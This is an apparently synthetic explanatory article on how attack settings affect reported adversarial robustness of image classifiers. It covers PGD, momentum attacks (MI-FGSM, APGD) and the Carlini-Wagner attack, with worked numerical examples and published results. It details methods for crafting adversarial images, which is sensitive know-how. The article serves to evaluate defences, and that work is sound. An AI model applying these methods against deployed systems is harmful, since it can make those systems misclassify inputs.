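# Momentum PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack as robustness checks, and how attack settings change reported robustness

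## What a robust accuracy figure measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Image classifiers are the usual test case. Researchers who propose a defence, meaning a classifier trained or modified to withstand such inputs, normally report its robust accuracy. They run an attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, on every test image and count the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. Two common attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD), often with a momentum term, and the attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016. The tester chooses the settings for both, and those choices change the reported accuracy.

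The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labelled "panda" and moved every input value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with high confidence, though a person sees no difference between the pictures. They attributed the error to small changes adding up. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs with average weight size m, and each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε·m·n, which is large when n is in the thousands.

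### The threat model

"Slightly" needs a definition before anyone can measure anything. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask every defence paper to state a threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The goal is usually any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and sometimes one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For images, the limit on what the attacker may do is usually a set of allowed inputs around the original image x:

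x′ is allowed if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every value of x′ lies in [0, 1]

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attack change each value by up to 8.

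The perturbation budget ε has to be small enough that the true label cannot change. At ε = 0.5 an attack can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that still reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, having tested with a single weak attack. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not stay within an ℓ∞ limit. They defend the set-up by arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

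### Why the figure is an upper bound

A tester would ideally measure worst-case robust accuracy, the share of test images for which every allowed x′ gets the right label. But testers cannot check every x′ individually. At ε = 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 options, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the allowed set can hold 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

An attack tries a handful of them. If the classifier gets one wrong, the tester has proof that the original image is vulnerable. If the classifier gets them all right, the tester knows about those points and nothing certain about the others. So for every attack A that stays inside the allowed set,

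worst-case robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under A.

Combining attacks, and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds, can only tighten the bound. Ordinary test accuracy has no such upward bias, because a random sample of images is as likely to make the model look too bad as too good. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, formalise this contrast and use "obscurity" to mean the gap between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss a given attack reaches. This gap can account for most of a reported robust accuracy. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence from 2017, had a robust accuracy of 75% under the original style of evaluation, and their stronger attack reduced it to below 10% with the same budget of 8/255.

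For small networks, a solver can sometimes find the exact answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a verifier that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. It found one for every test image on which PGD had succeeded. In every case listed, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, it also proved a higher error rate than PGD had shown, so PGD had missed some adversarial examples. When the exact answer cannot be computed, a certificate (a proof that the loss cannot exceed some value) can still bound the worst case. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) brackets the true worst-case loss between a certificate above and the loss reached by PGD below. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but noted in 2019 that verifying even modestly sized networks was often computationally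 infeasible. Most published figures therefore come from attacks alone.

### How the attack searches

A classifier computes one score per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and picks the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and −1 and the picture shows a cat. The probability of cat is 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If an attack shifts the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and −1, the loss rises to 0.84 and the predicted class changes to dog.

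The attacker wants to change the label, and cross-entropy is an imperfect proxy for that because it can rise without the label changing. With logits of 1.02, 1 and 1, for example, the loss rises to 1.09 but the label is still cat. The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids this mismatch by comparing logits directly. Cross-entropy is useful to the attacker because its gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss L grows as that pixel gets brighter.

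The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses that gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On a linear two-class model, this is the worst possible perturbation. On a deep network, the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss a distance ε away. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

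PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ), for t = 0, …, T − 1

Here α is the step size, T is the number of iterations, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. In the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel separately. The starting point x₀ is either the original image or, more often, a random point in the allowed set. "PGD-20" means T = 20.

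The following example shows one step on three pixels, with invented pixel values and gradients. It uses the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 3 | 200 |
| Random start | 125 | 1 | 193 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.003 |
| After the sign step | 127 | −1 | 191 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 128 | 0 to 11 | 192 to 208 |
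| After projection | 127 | 0 | 192 |

Pixel 1 moves by the full step. Pixel 2 is well within the budget, but a full step would take it below 0, which is black, so clipping to the valid range sets it to 0. Pixel 3 has reached the budget limit, 8 below its original value. Its gradient is more than a hundred times weaker than the others', but its step before clipping was also 2 because the sign function discards magnitude.

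Adding attack steps lowered the measured accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. The network labels 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. All three figures are valid upper bounds on its robust accuracy, so the lowest makes the other two redundant.

The true robust accuracy could be lower than 45.8%, but it is harder to say by how much. Mądry and colleagues thought PGD came close to the best that any gradient-based attack could do. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different places with very similar losses, though they granted that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free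 Attacks*, later found that PGD as commonly run can significantly overestimate robustness, which they trace to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

### What the attacker knows, and how defences respond

All the attacks above are white-box, meaning they use the gradients of the model under test. A transfer attack builds the adversarial input on a different model and tries it on the target, which works because models often share mistakes, but it is usually weaker than a white-box attack. On the CIFAR-10 network just described, PGD-7 run on an independently trained copy left 64.2% accuracy. PGD-7 run on a copy with ordinary training left 86.0%, only slightly below the network's accuracy on clean images. Carlini and colleagues want defences to be tested against an attacker who knows everything about them except secrets that are easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers. Cryptographers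 follow the same principle when they publish their algorithms and hide only the keys.

The main defence in this literature is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the training images and fits the model to the attacked versions. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the trainer chooses the weights that minimise the average of the highest loss attainable within the allowed set of perturbations. Finding that highest loss is also the attacker's problem, so a weak attack undermines the training as well as the test. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut a digit classifier's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of inputs but showed no robustness to PGD.

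One way this happens is gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to an attack although adversarial inputs still exist nearby. It can be unintentional. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019 whose logits were so far apart that the softmax probability of the correct class was practically 1. The cross-entropy gradient then rounded to zero for almost every pixel, so PGD had no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradients and gave a much lower robust accuracy, without changing any of the model's decisions.

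### Fixed budget or minimum distance

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. It takes ε as given and looks for an allowed input that the classifier gets wrong, so each image yields a yes or a no. The original Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-distance attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to the classifier giving x′ a wrong label

Each image then yields a distance, and robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. If four images have true distances of 3, 7, 12 and 20 (in units of 1/255), robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 16/255. One run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run, or a search over budgets, for each point on it. With no limit on the change, a minimum-distance attack should always succeed, so Carlini and colleagues recommend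 reporting the mean or median distance instead of a success rate. As before, a poor search makes the model look more robust than it is, here because the distances it returns are too long.

### What a PGD evaluation has to fix

A PGD result depends on the norm, the valid range and seven other settings. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) states its choices in full and tests small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images.

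| Setting | Durgule's choice | How a weak choice raises the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.1 and 0.2 (ℓ∞) | Fewer inputs are open to the attack |
| Step size α | 0.25 ε | Tiny steps stop short of the edge of the allowed set; huge ones jump over the errors |
| Iteration count T | 20 | The run ends while the loss is still rising |
| Start | Random point within ε | The gradient at the original image may mislead |
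| Restarts | Three runs, any success counts | A single run can end at a poor local maximum |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | The gradient can vanish on a very confident model |
| Momentum | None | Successive steps can pull against each other |

Unlike the other attack settings, the budget ε is part of the threat model. Durgule's network trained at ε = 0.1 scores 72.98% when tested at 0.1 and 8.35% when tested at 0.2. The two results are consistent because they measure robustness to perturbations of different sizes. A figure a paper reports at a small ε may be correct, but it comes from an easier test.

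The remaining six settings govern how well the attack searches. If poor settings make the attack miss an adversarial example, the image counts as a success for the defence. A poor search cannot produce false adversarial examples to offset these misses, so it can only inflate the reported robustness. Researchers usually test their own defences, and they have little to gain from a stronger attack. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, removes most of these choices. When testers do choose the settings, Carlini and colleagues ask them to report every setting and how they chose it, whereas a label such as "PGD-20" gives only the number of steps, T.

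## Momentum and the decay factor

Plain PGD uses each gradient for one step and then discards it. If a pixel's gradient is positive at one iteration and negative at the next, the pixel moves up by α and then back down, so the two steps make no progress on that pixel. Momentum is the usual remedy in numerical optimisation. With momentum, the attack steps along a running combination of the current and earlier gradients, in which short reversals largely cancel and persistent trends remain. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to adversarial examples in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* and named the method the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM.

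### MI-FGSM line by line

The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x, with an empty accumulator, g₀ = 0. Each of the T iterations then has three lines:

ĝₜ = ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)‖₁

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ĝₜ

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first line divides the gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Plain PGD doesn't need this step because it uses only the signs of the entries. When an attack adds gradients together, their sizes matter, and Dong and colleagues noticed that the scale varies between iterations. The cross-entropy gradient, which Croce and Hein write out, suggests one reason. It weights the gradient of the correct class's logit by 1 − p_y and the gradient of each wrong class's logit by that class's probability. When the model assigns 99.9% probability to the correct class, all these weights are tiny, and they grow as the attack progresses.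 Without normalisation, the larger, later gradients would outweigh the earlier ones.

The second line is the momentum. Writing out the recursion shows what μ does:

gₜ₊₁ = ĝₜ + μ · ĝₜ₋₁ + μ² · ĝₜ₋₂ + …

"Decay factor" is a slightly misleading name, because a higher μ means slower decay. At μ = 0, MI-FGSM uses only the current gradient and becomes iterative FGSM, which is PGD started from the original image. At μ = 0.5, a gradient from three iterations ago has an eighth of the current one's weight. At μ = 1, all gradients have equal weight. Above 1, older gradients have more weight than newer ones. For example, at μ = 2, the first of ten gradients has a weight of 512 in the final step, while the other nine have a combined weight of 511.

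The third line uses only the sign of the accumulator, so the steps do not get longer as the accumulator grows. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T so that T steps stay within the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, they replace sign(g) with g/‖g‖₂. For a targeted attack, they take steps to reduce the loss for the target label.

The table below follows one pixel through four iterations, with invented gradients of 0.6, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.4. Each cell shows the accumulator, whose sign sets the direction of the step. Real gradient entries would be far smaller after normalisation, but only their relative sizes affect the sign.

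| Gradient | μ = 0 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.75 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.55 | +0.64 | +0.8 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.13 | +0.08 | +0.4 |
| Net movement | 0 | 0 | 4α | 4α |

At μ = 0 and μ = 0.5, the pixel moves up, down, up and down, ending where it started. At 0.75 and 1, it moves up four times. The behavior changes at μ = 2/3, where the decayed 0.6 exactly offsets the new −0.4. The four gradients average +0.1, a weak upward trend that the pixel follows only at the higher settings.

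The same memory makes the attack slow to change direction. Suppose the pixel first gets five gradients of +0.5, and every later gradient is −0.5. At μ = 0.5, the accumulator is 0.97 after the fifth gradient. The next step halves it to 0.48 and adds −0.5, so the accumulator becomes negative and the pixel reverses at once. At μ = 0.75, the pixel reverses on the second negative gradient. At μ = 1, the accumulator reaches 2.5 and then loses 0.5 per step, so the pixel moves the wrong way four more times, stays still once when the accumulator reaches zero, and reverses only on the sixth step. A run of ten iterations ends before that, leaving the pixel 0.9 ε above its original value even though half of the gradients were negative.

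### What momentum does for transfer

Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes. They used ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, T = 10 and μ = 1.0. Four of their seven networks had ordinary training, and the other three had ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images made using other networks to the training data. The table gives some of the attack success rates in per cent.

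| Attack built on | Tried on | FGSM | Iterative, no momentum | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 (white-box) | 72.9 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
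| ResNet-152 | Inception v3 | 26.7 to 35.0 for the two attacks without momentum | | 53.6 |

All seven networks labelled all these photographs correctly before the attack, so robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate. Testing Inception v4 with adversarial images built on Inception v3 would have given a robust accuracy of 77.2% without momentum and 51.2% with it.

White-box success was near 100% with or without momentum. The networks had no defence against a large budget, so the plain attack left little room for improvement. Dong and colleagues claim in the introduction to their 2017 paper that momentum raises success in both white-box and black-box attacks, but their single-network results show an improvement over the iterative attack only in the black-box case. There was slightly more room for a white-box gain when they attacked three networks at once by averaging the networks' predicted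 probabilities, which is a harder problem. Momentum raised success from 95.1% to 97.1% in one case, but in another, success fell from 99.9% to 99.8%.

Networks with ensemble adversarial training resisted adversarial images built on a single network, whether or not the attack used momentum. An attack on six networks at once, using averaged logits and 20 iterations, worked better. It fooled one adversarially trained network outside the six on 18.7% of images without momentum and 40.3% with momentum.

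To choose μ, they built attacks on Inception v3 with values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Success against each of the other three ordinary networks rose until μ was near 1.0 and then fell. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the sweep in steps of 0.2 on several attacks, using 10,000 ImageNet images and VGG-16 as the source network. The attacks transferred best with μ at 1.0 or 1.2. They also raised MI-FGSM's average transfer success from 55.6% to 64.4% by filling the accumulator with gradients from five random points near the image instead of starting it at zero.

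### Why it helps, and the 2017 competition

Dong and colleagues attribute the transfer gain to steadier update directions. They measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and found it was higher with momentum. They argue that different networks have similar decision boundaries, but each also has small regions of error of its own. Iterative attacks without momentum move into the nearest such region, and the resulting image fools only that network. Steadier updates are more likely to bypass these regions and reach an error that other networks share.

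They offer a second explanation. Steady steps add up, so the final perturbation has a larger ℓ2 norm, and a larger change may transfer better. In the first worked example, the pixel ends at 4α with high μ and at zero with low μ. The direction of the perturbation must also matter, because FGSM already makes practically the largest ℓ2 change that the budget allows, and it still reached only 28.2% on Inception v4, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM.

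Momentum also reduces the loss of transfer that comes with extra iterations. When Dong and colleagues went from one iteration to ten, the attack without momentum transferred less and less, while transfer with MI-FGSM stayed level. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports that, in tests on models that classify sound and video together, momentum eased overfitting to the source model, but enough iterations still reduced transfer.

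The method became well known through a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). Entrants submitted attacks without access to the defences, so the contest rewarded attacks that transferred to unseen models. The organisers ran 91 untargeted attacks on 5,000 secret images, with perturbation budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. The team behind MI-FGSM won both attack tracks. Its untargeted entry fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for FGSM, the best baseline.

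The winning entry used momentum but also attacked a weighted combination of eight networks, and the runner-up scored 77.7%, so momentum alone does not account for the win. The contest ranked entries by their average over all defences, whereas a robustness check tests one defence at a time. The winning attack's lowest success rate against any one defence was 13.6% of images, while the runner-up's was 34.1%.

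### Transfer studies since 2024

The 2017 settings have become defaults. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still lists T = 10 steps, a step size of α = 1.6/255 and a decay factor of μ = 1.0 for its MI-FGSM baseline. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests transfer attacks on recent defences, keeps the same T and μ but uses α = 2/255. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a related momentum attack and cites the paper that introduced it for μ = 1 as the best value.

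The broadest recent comparison comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They built attacks on ResNet-50 and tried them on seven other ordinary networks and five defences, again with ε = 16/255 and T = 10. White-box success was 99.6% without momentum and 99.9% with it. Average success on the other twelve targets rose from 21.7% to 33.1%. (Their published averages, 27.7% and 38.3%, are higher because they include the white-box result.)

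Almost none of that gain carried over to the adversarially trained target. In that transfer test, MI-FGSM raised success only from 39.7% to 40.6%, and single-step FGSM reached 40.0%. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, so some of these successes may be images that the model gets wrong without any attack.

Newer momentum variants mostly change where the attack measures the gradient or how it scales the step. Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point the image would reach by following the accumulated direction. In the same comparison, its success rate on VGG-16 was 66.5%, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds adaptive scaling to several momentum attacks. With ResNet-34 as the source, this improved MI-FGSM's transfer by 1.0 to 4.3 points, depending on the target. Every version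 had a white-box success rate of 100%.

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) finds that shrinking the steps over the run improves both the attack's stability and its transfer. The gain is only moderate when the underlying momentum method is already stable, which fits the explanation from 2017. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) varies a momentum coefficient inside its sampling procedure, settles on 0.9, and finds only a slight effect on transfer. All of these studies concern transfer, so their best settings may not be the best for a white-box attack.

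### The other form of momentum

APGD, the step-adjusting attack that Croce and Hein built into AutoAttack, also has momentum, but of a different form. It first takes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point z. It then moves part of the way towards z and adds a fraction of its previous displacement:

zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + w · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + (1 − w) · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The weight w on the new step is 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the previous displacement. Croce and Hein write α for this weight and η for the step size, so readers can easily confuse the two. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) uses the same symbols when it restates the rule. Croce and Hein included momentum because APGD begins with very large steps, and they wanted each move to keep some bias from the one before.

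MI-FGSM adds up gradients and then takes the sign, whereas APGD takes the sign first and then combines the new step with the previous displacement. Assume a constant step size α, a first step without momentum (as in APGD) and a pixel that stays clear of the edges of the allowed set. For the four gradients in the earlier table, APGD's rule then moves the pixel by +α, −0.5α, +0.63α and −0.59α. The pixel still reverses every time, but each move after the first is shorter than α, and the length would settle at 0.6α if the gradient kept alternating. The new step contributes 0.75α, while the previous displacement is at most α long and so contributes at most 0.25α. Under these conditions, the current gradient always determines the direction of the move, and momentum changes only its length.

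The two coefficients are therefore not interchangeable. MI-FGSM with μ = 0.75 moved that pixel up four times in a row, while APGD with w = 0.75 reversed its direction at every step. Switching momentum off requires μ = 0 in MI-FGSM but w = 1 in APGD. Even 1 − w is not equivalent to μ. If a gradient of 1.0 is followed by one of −0.1, MI-FGSM with μ = 0.25 has an accumulator of 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 and keeps moving the pixel up. APGD with w = 0.75 also gives the previous displacement a weight of 0.25, but it moves the pixel down because its step doesn't depend on the size of the second gradient. A paper that reports "momentum 0.75" therefore also needs to give the update rule to specify its attack.

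### What momentum adds to a white-box audit

Transfer does not matter to a tester with full access to a defence. In 2020, Croce and Hein compared PGD with and without momentum on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, taken from defence papers of 2018 to 2020. They attacked each model at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, using APGD's form of momentum at w = 0.75 for the momentum version. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They used the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images, and they repeated the comparison with three loss functions. The figures below are robust accuracies in per cent under cross-entropy.

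| Model | Momentum | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | No | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 |
| | Yes | 44.94 | 44.81 | 44.99 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | No | 90.75 | 90.88 | 91.97 |
| | Yes | 90.37 | 90.29 | 91.03 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | No | 71.69 | 71.42 | 62.52 |
| | Yes | 71.77 | 71.48 | 68.88 |

Among the fixed-step versions, momentum with α = ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy regardless of the loss, but its lead was small. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, adding momentum at that step size lowered robust accuracy from 44.83% to 44.81%, a difference of two images in 10,000. On their MNIST model, it lowered robust accuracy from 90.88% to 90.29%.

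The other models show the same pattern. At α = ε/4 with cross-entropy, momentum lowered robust accuracy on 30 of the 43 models, raised it on seven and left it unchanged on six. The median reduction was 0.03 percentage points. Robust accuracy changed by more than one point on only three models, two of them MNIST models, and the average reduction across the nine MNIST models was about half a point. Croce and Hein also ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes on two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 models. Leaving out momentum clearly weakened the attack on MNIST but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

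Momentum made a bigger difference when the step size was badly chosen. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the results for the three step sizes span 1.63 points without momentum and 0.18 points with it, mostly because the result at α = 2ε falls from 46.46% to 44.99%. A likely reason is that a step of 2ε spans the whole allowed range of a pixel, so plain PGD can only move each pixel from one end of the range to the other. Momentum shortens these moves. If a pixel starts at its original value, rises to +ε and then gets a negative gradient, plain PGD moves it to −ε, while PGD with momentum moves it to −0.25ε. The attack can then test perturbations inside the allowed set as well as those at its corners.

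Momentum made the attack much weaker on Zhang and Xu's defence, a form of adversarial training from 2020. Robust accuracy at α = 2ε rose from 62.52% to 68.88%. Croce and Hein suspect that defences on which this huge step works best have distorted the loss surface, so that PGD succeeds as a kind of informed random search. If so, momentum would weaken the attack by damping the jumps that make the search useful. Across the 43 models, momentum at this step size raised robust accuracy on nine and lowered it on 33. All six figures for Zhang and Xu's defence were far too high, since AutoAttack brought its robust accuracy down to 36.45%. Comparing only runs with and without momentum would have missed most of this overestimate.

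Momentum requires no extra gradient computations, so there is little reason to leave it out. A tester who doubts whether it helps against a particular defence can run the attack with and without it and combine the results.

These results don't show which μ is best for a white-box test, because the 2020 comparison used APGD's form of momentum with a single weight. Benchmarks run the MI-FGSM form in white-box tests, though not always with its inventors' settings. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues keep μ = 1.0 but use α = 0.15 ε and 20 iterations. The steps add up to 3ε, so the attack has to clip pixels at the budget limit. Clipping doesn't change the accumulated gradient, so a pixel at the limit stays there until enough opposing gradients have cancelled the stored ones, which can take several iterations at μ = 1.

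*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) varies μ with white-box access, but its attacks fail when the model misclassifies the altered image, the reverse of the normal goal. The success rate of the sign-based version rose from 81% at μ = 0 to 99% at μ = 1.0, then fell to 95% at μ = 1.4. The rate for a version that steps along the gradient itself rose from 64% to 99%, then fell to 51%. These results show that the decay factor can greatly affect success even when the attack does not have to transfer to another model, but they come from a different search problem and do not measure any defence's robust accuracy.

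Current evaluations of defences often use momentum through APGD. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes APGD as its white-box method and notes that the original PGD had no momentum term. By default, AutoAttack uses the momentum weight of 0.75 from 2020 and adjusts the step size during the run.

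## The original Carlini-Wagner attack and its settings

Unlike PGD, the original Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack is a minimum-distance attack, so poor settings produce a distance that is too large. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner built versions for the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, and for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. "C&W" usually means the ℓ2 version. Many papers also use "CW" for PGD with the C&W loss inside a fixed ε, which is a different attack.

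### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Each run aims at a chosen wrong label t. Gradient descent cannot use the constraint that the classifier must give x′ this label, because the label jumps from one class to the next and has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore move it into the quantity they minimise:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared ℓ2 distance. The function f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest of the other logits, and the constant c sets the weight of f relative to the distance. The confidence parameter κ is normally 0.

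Suppose the target is dog for the earlier picture of a cat, which has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship. Then f = 2 − 1 = 1. If the attack shifts the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and −1, the gap becomes −0.2, and with κ = 0 the penalty is f = max(−0.2, 0) = 0. The attack can then improve only by reducing the distance, so it pulls the image back towards the original and settles close to the decision boundary, where the label is about to flip back to cat.

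An untargeted version uses the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner consider this faster but often less accurate than attacking every wrong label in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step works poorly with momentum, because the clipped image is not the one that the optimiser's next update expects. Clipping inside the objective instead can leave a pixel stranded far beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by optimising a new variable w for each pixel:

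x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ is valid whatever w is. At w = 0 the pixel is mid-grey (0.5), and at w = 2 it is 0.98. The slope of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. Gradients with respect to w are therefore much smaller for nearly black or nearly white pixels. Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner chose, partly compensates by scaling each variable's step according to its recent gradients. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam converged much faster.

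### Searching for c

At c = 0 the attack would never leave the original image. If c is very large, it moves in whatever direction lowers f fastest and ends further away than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below c = 0.1. Above c = 1 it always succeeded, but ended further from the original image. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance the best c gave in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

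Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, finds that value by starting at c = 0.001 and multiplying it by ten after every failed run. Once a run succeeds, the program repeatedly tries the midpoint between the highest c that failed and the lowest that succeeded. Every run starts again from the original image, and the program keeps the closest adversarial example from any iteration of any run. The table shows nine runs on one image, with invented distances.

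| Run | c | Result | Shortest distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Fails | None |
| 2 | 0.01 | Fails | None |
| 3 | 0.1 | Fails | None |
| 4 | 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 0.325 | Fails | 1.62 |
| 7 | 0.438 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 0.381 | Fails | 1.51 |
| 9 | 0.409 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

The search returns 1.49. With only five runs it would return 1.62, which is 9% too large, and with three it would find no adversarial example.

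### Seven ways to score a misclassification

The logit gap was one of seven candidates for f. Carlini and Wagner tested each candidate on 1,000 random instances, trying 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam iterations per value. They report the MNIST results and say CIFAR-10 gave the same ranking. The table shows success rates and mean ℓ2 distances with the tanh variable when the target is a random wrong label and when it is the hardest one.

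| Objective | Random: success | Random: distance | Hardest: success | Hardest: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| f₂: probability gap | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| f₃: smoothed probability gap | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| f₄: target's shortfall from probability 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| f₅: shifted log of target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
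| f₆: logit gap | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| f₇: smoothed logit gap | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

Carlini and Wagner report that the best and worst objectives differ in quality by a factor of three, and they call cross-entropy the worst. Their table supports these claims less clearly. Cross-entropy always succeeded, with distances 25% to 29% longer than those for the logit gap (f₆), whereas the three objectives built directly on probabilities often failed. A factor near three appears only when the attack targets the easiest wrong label, where the mean distance was 1.94 for f₆, 2.46 for cross-entropy and 5.01 for f₄, one of the probability-based objectives.

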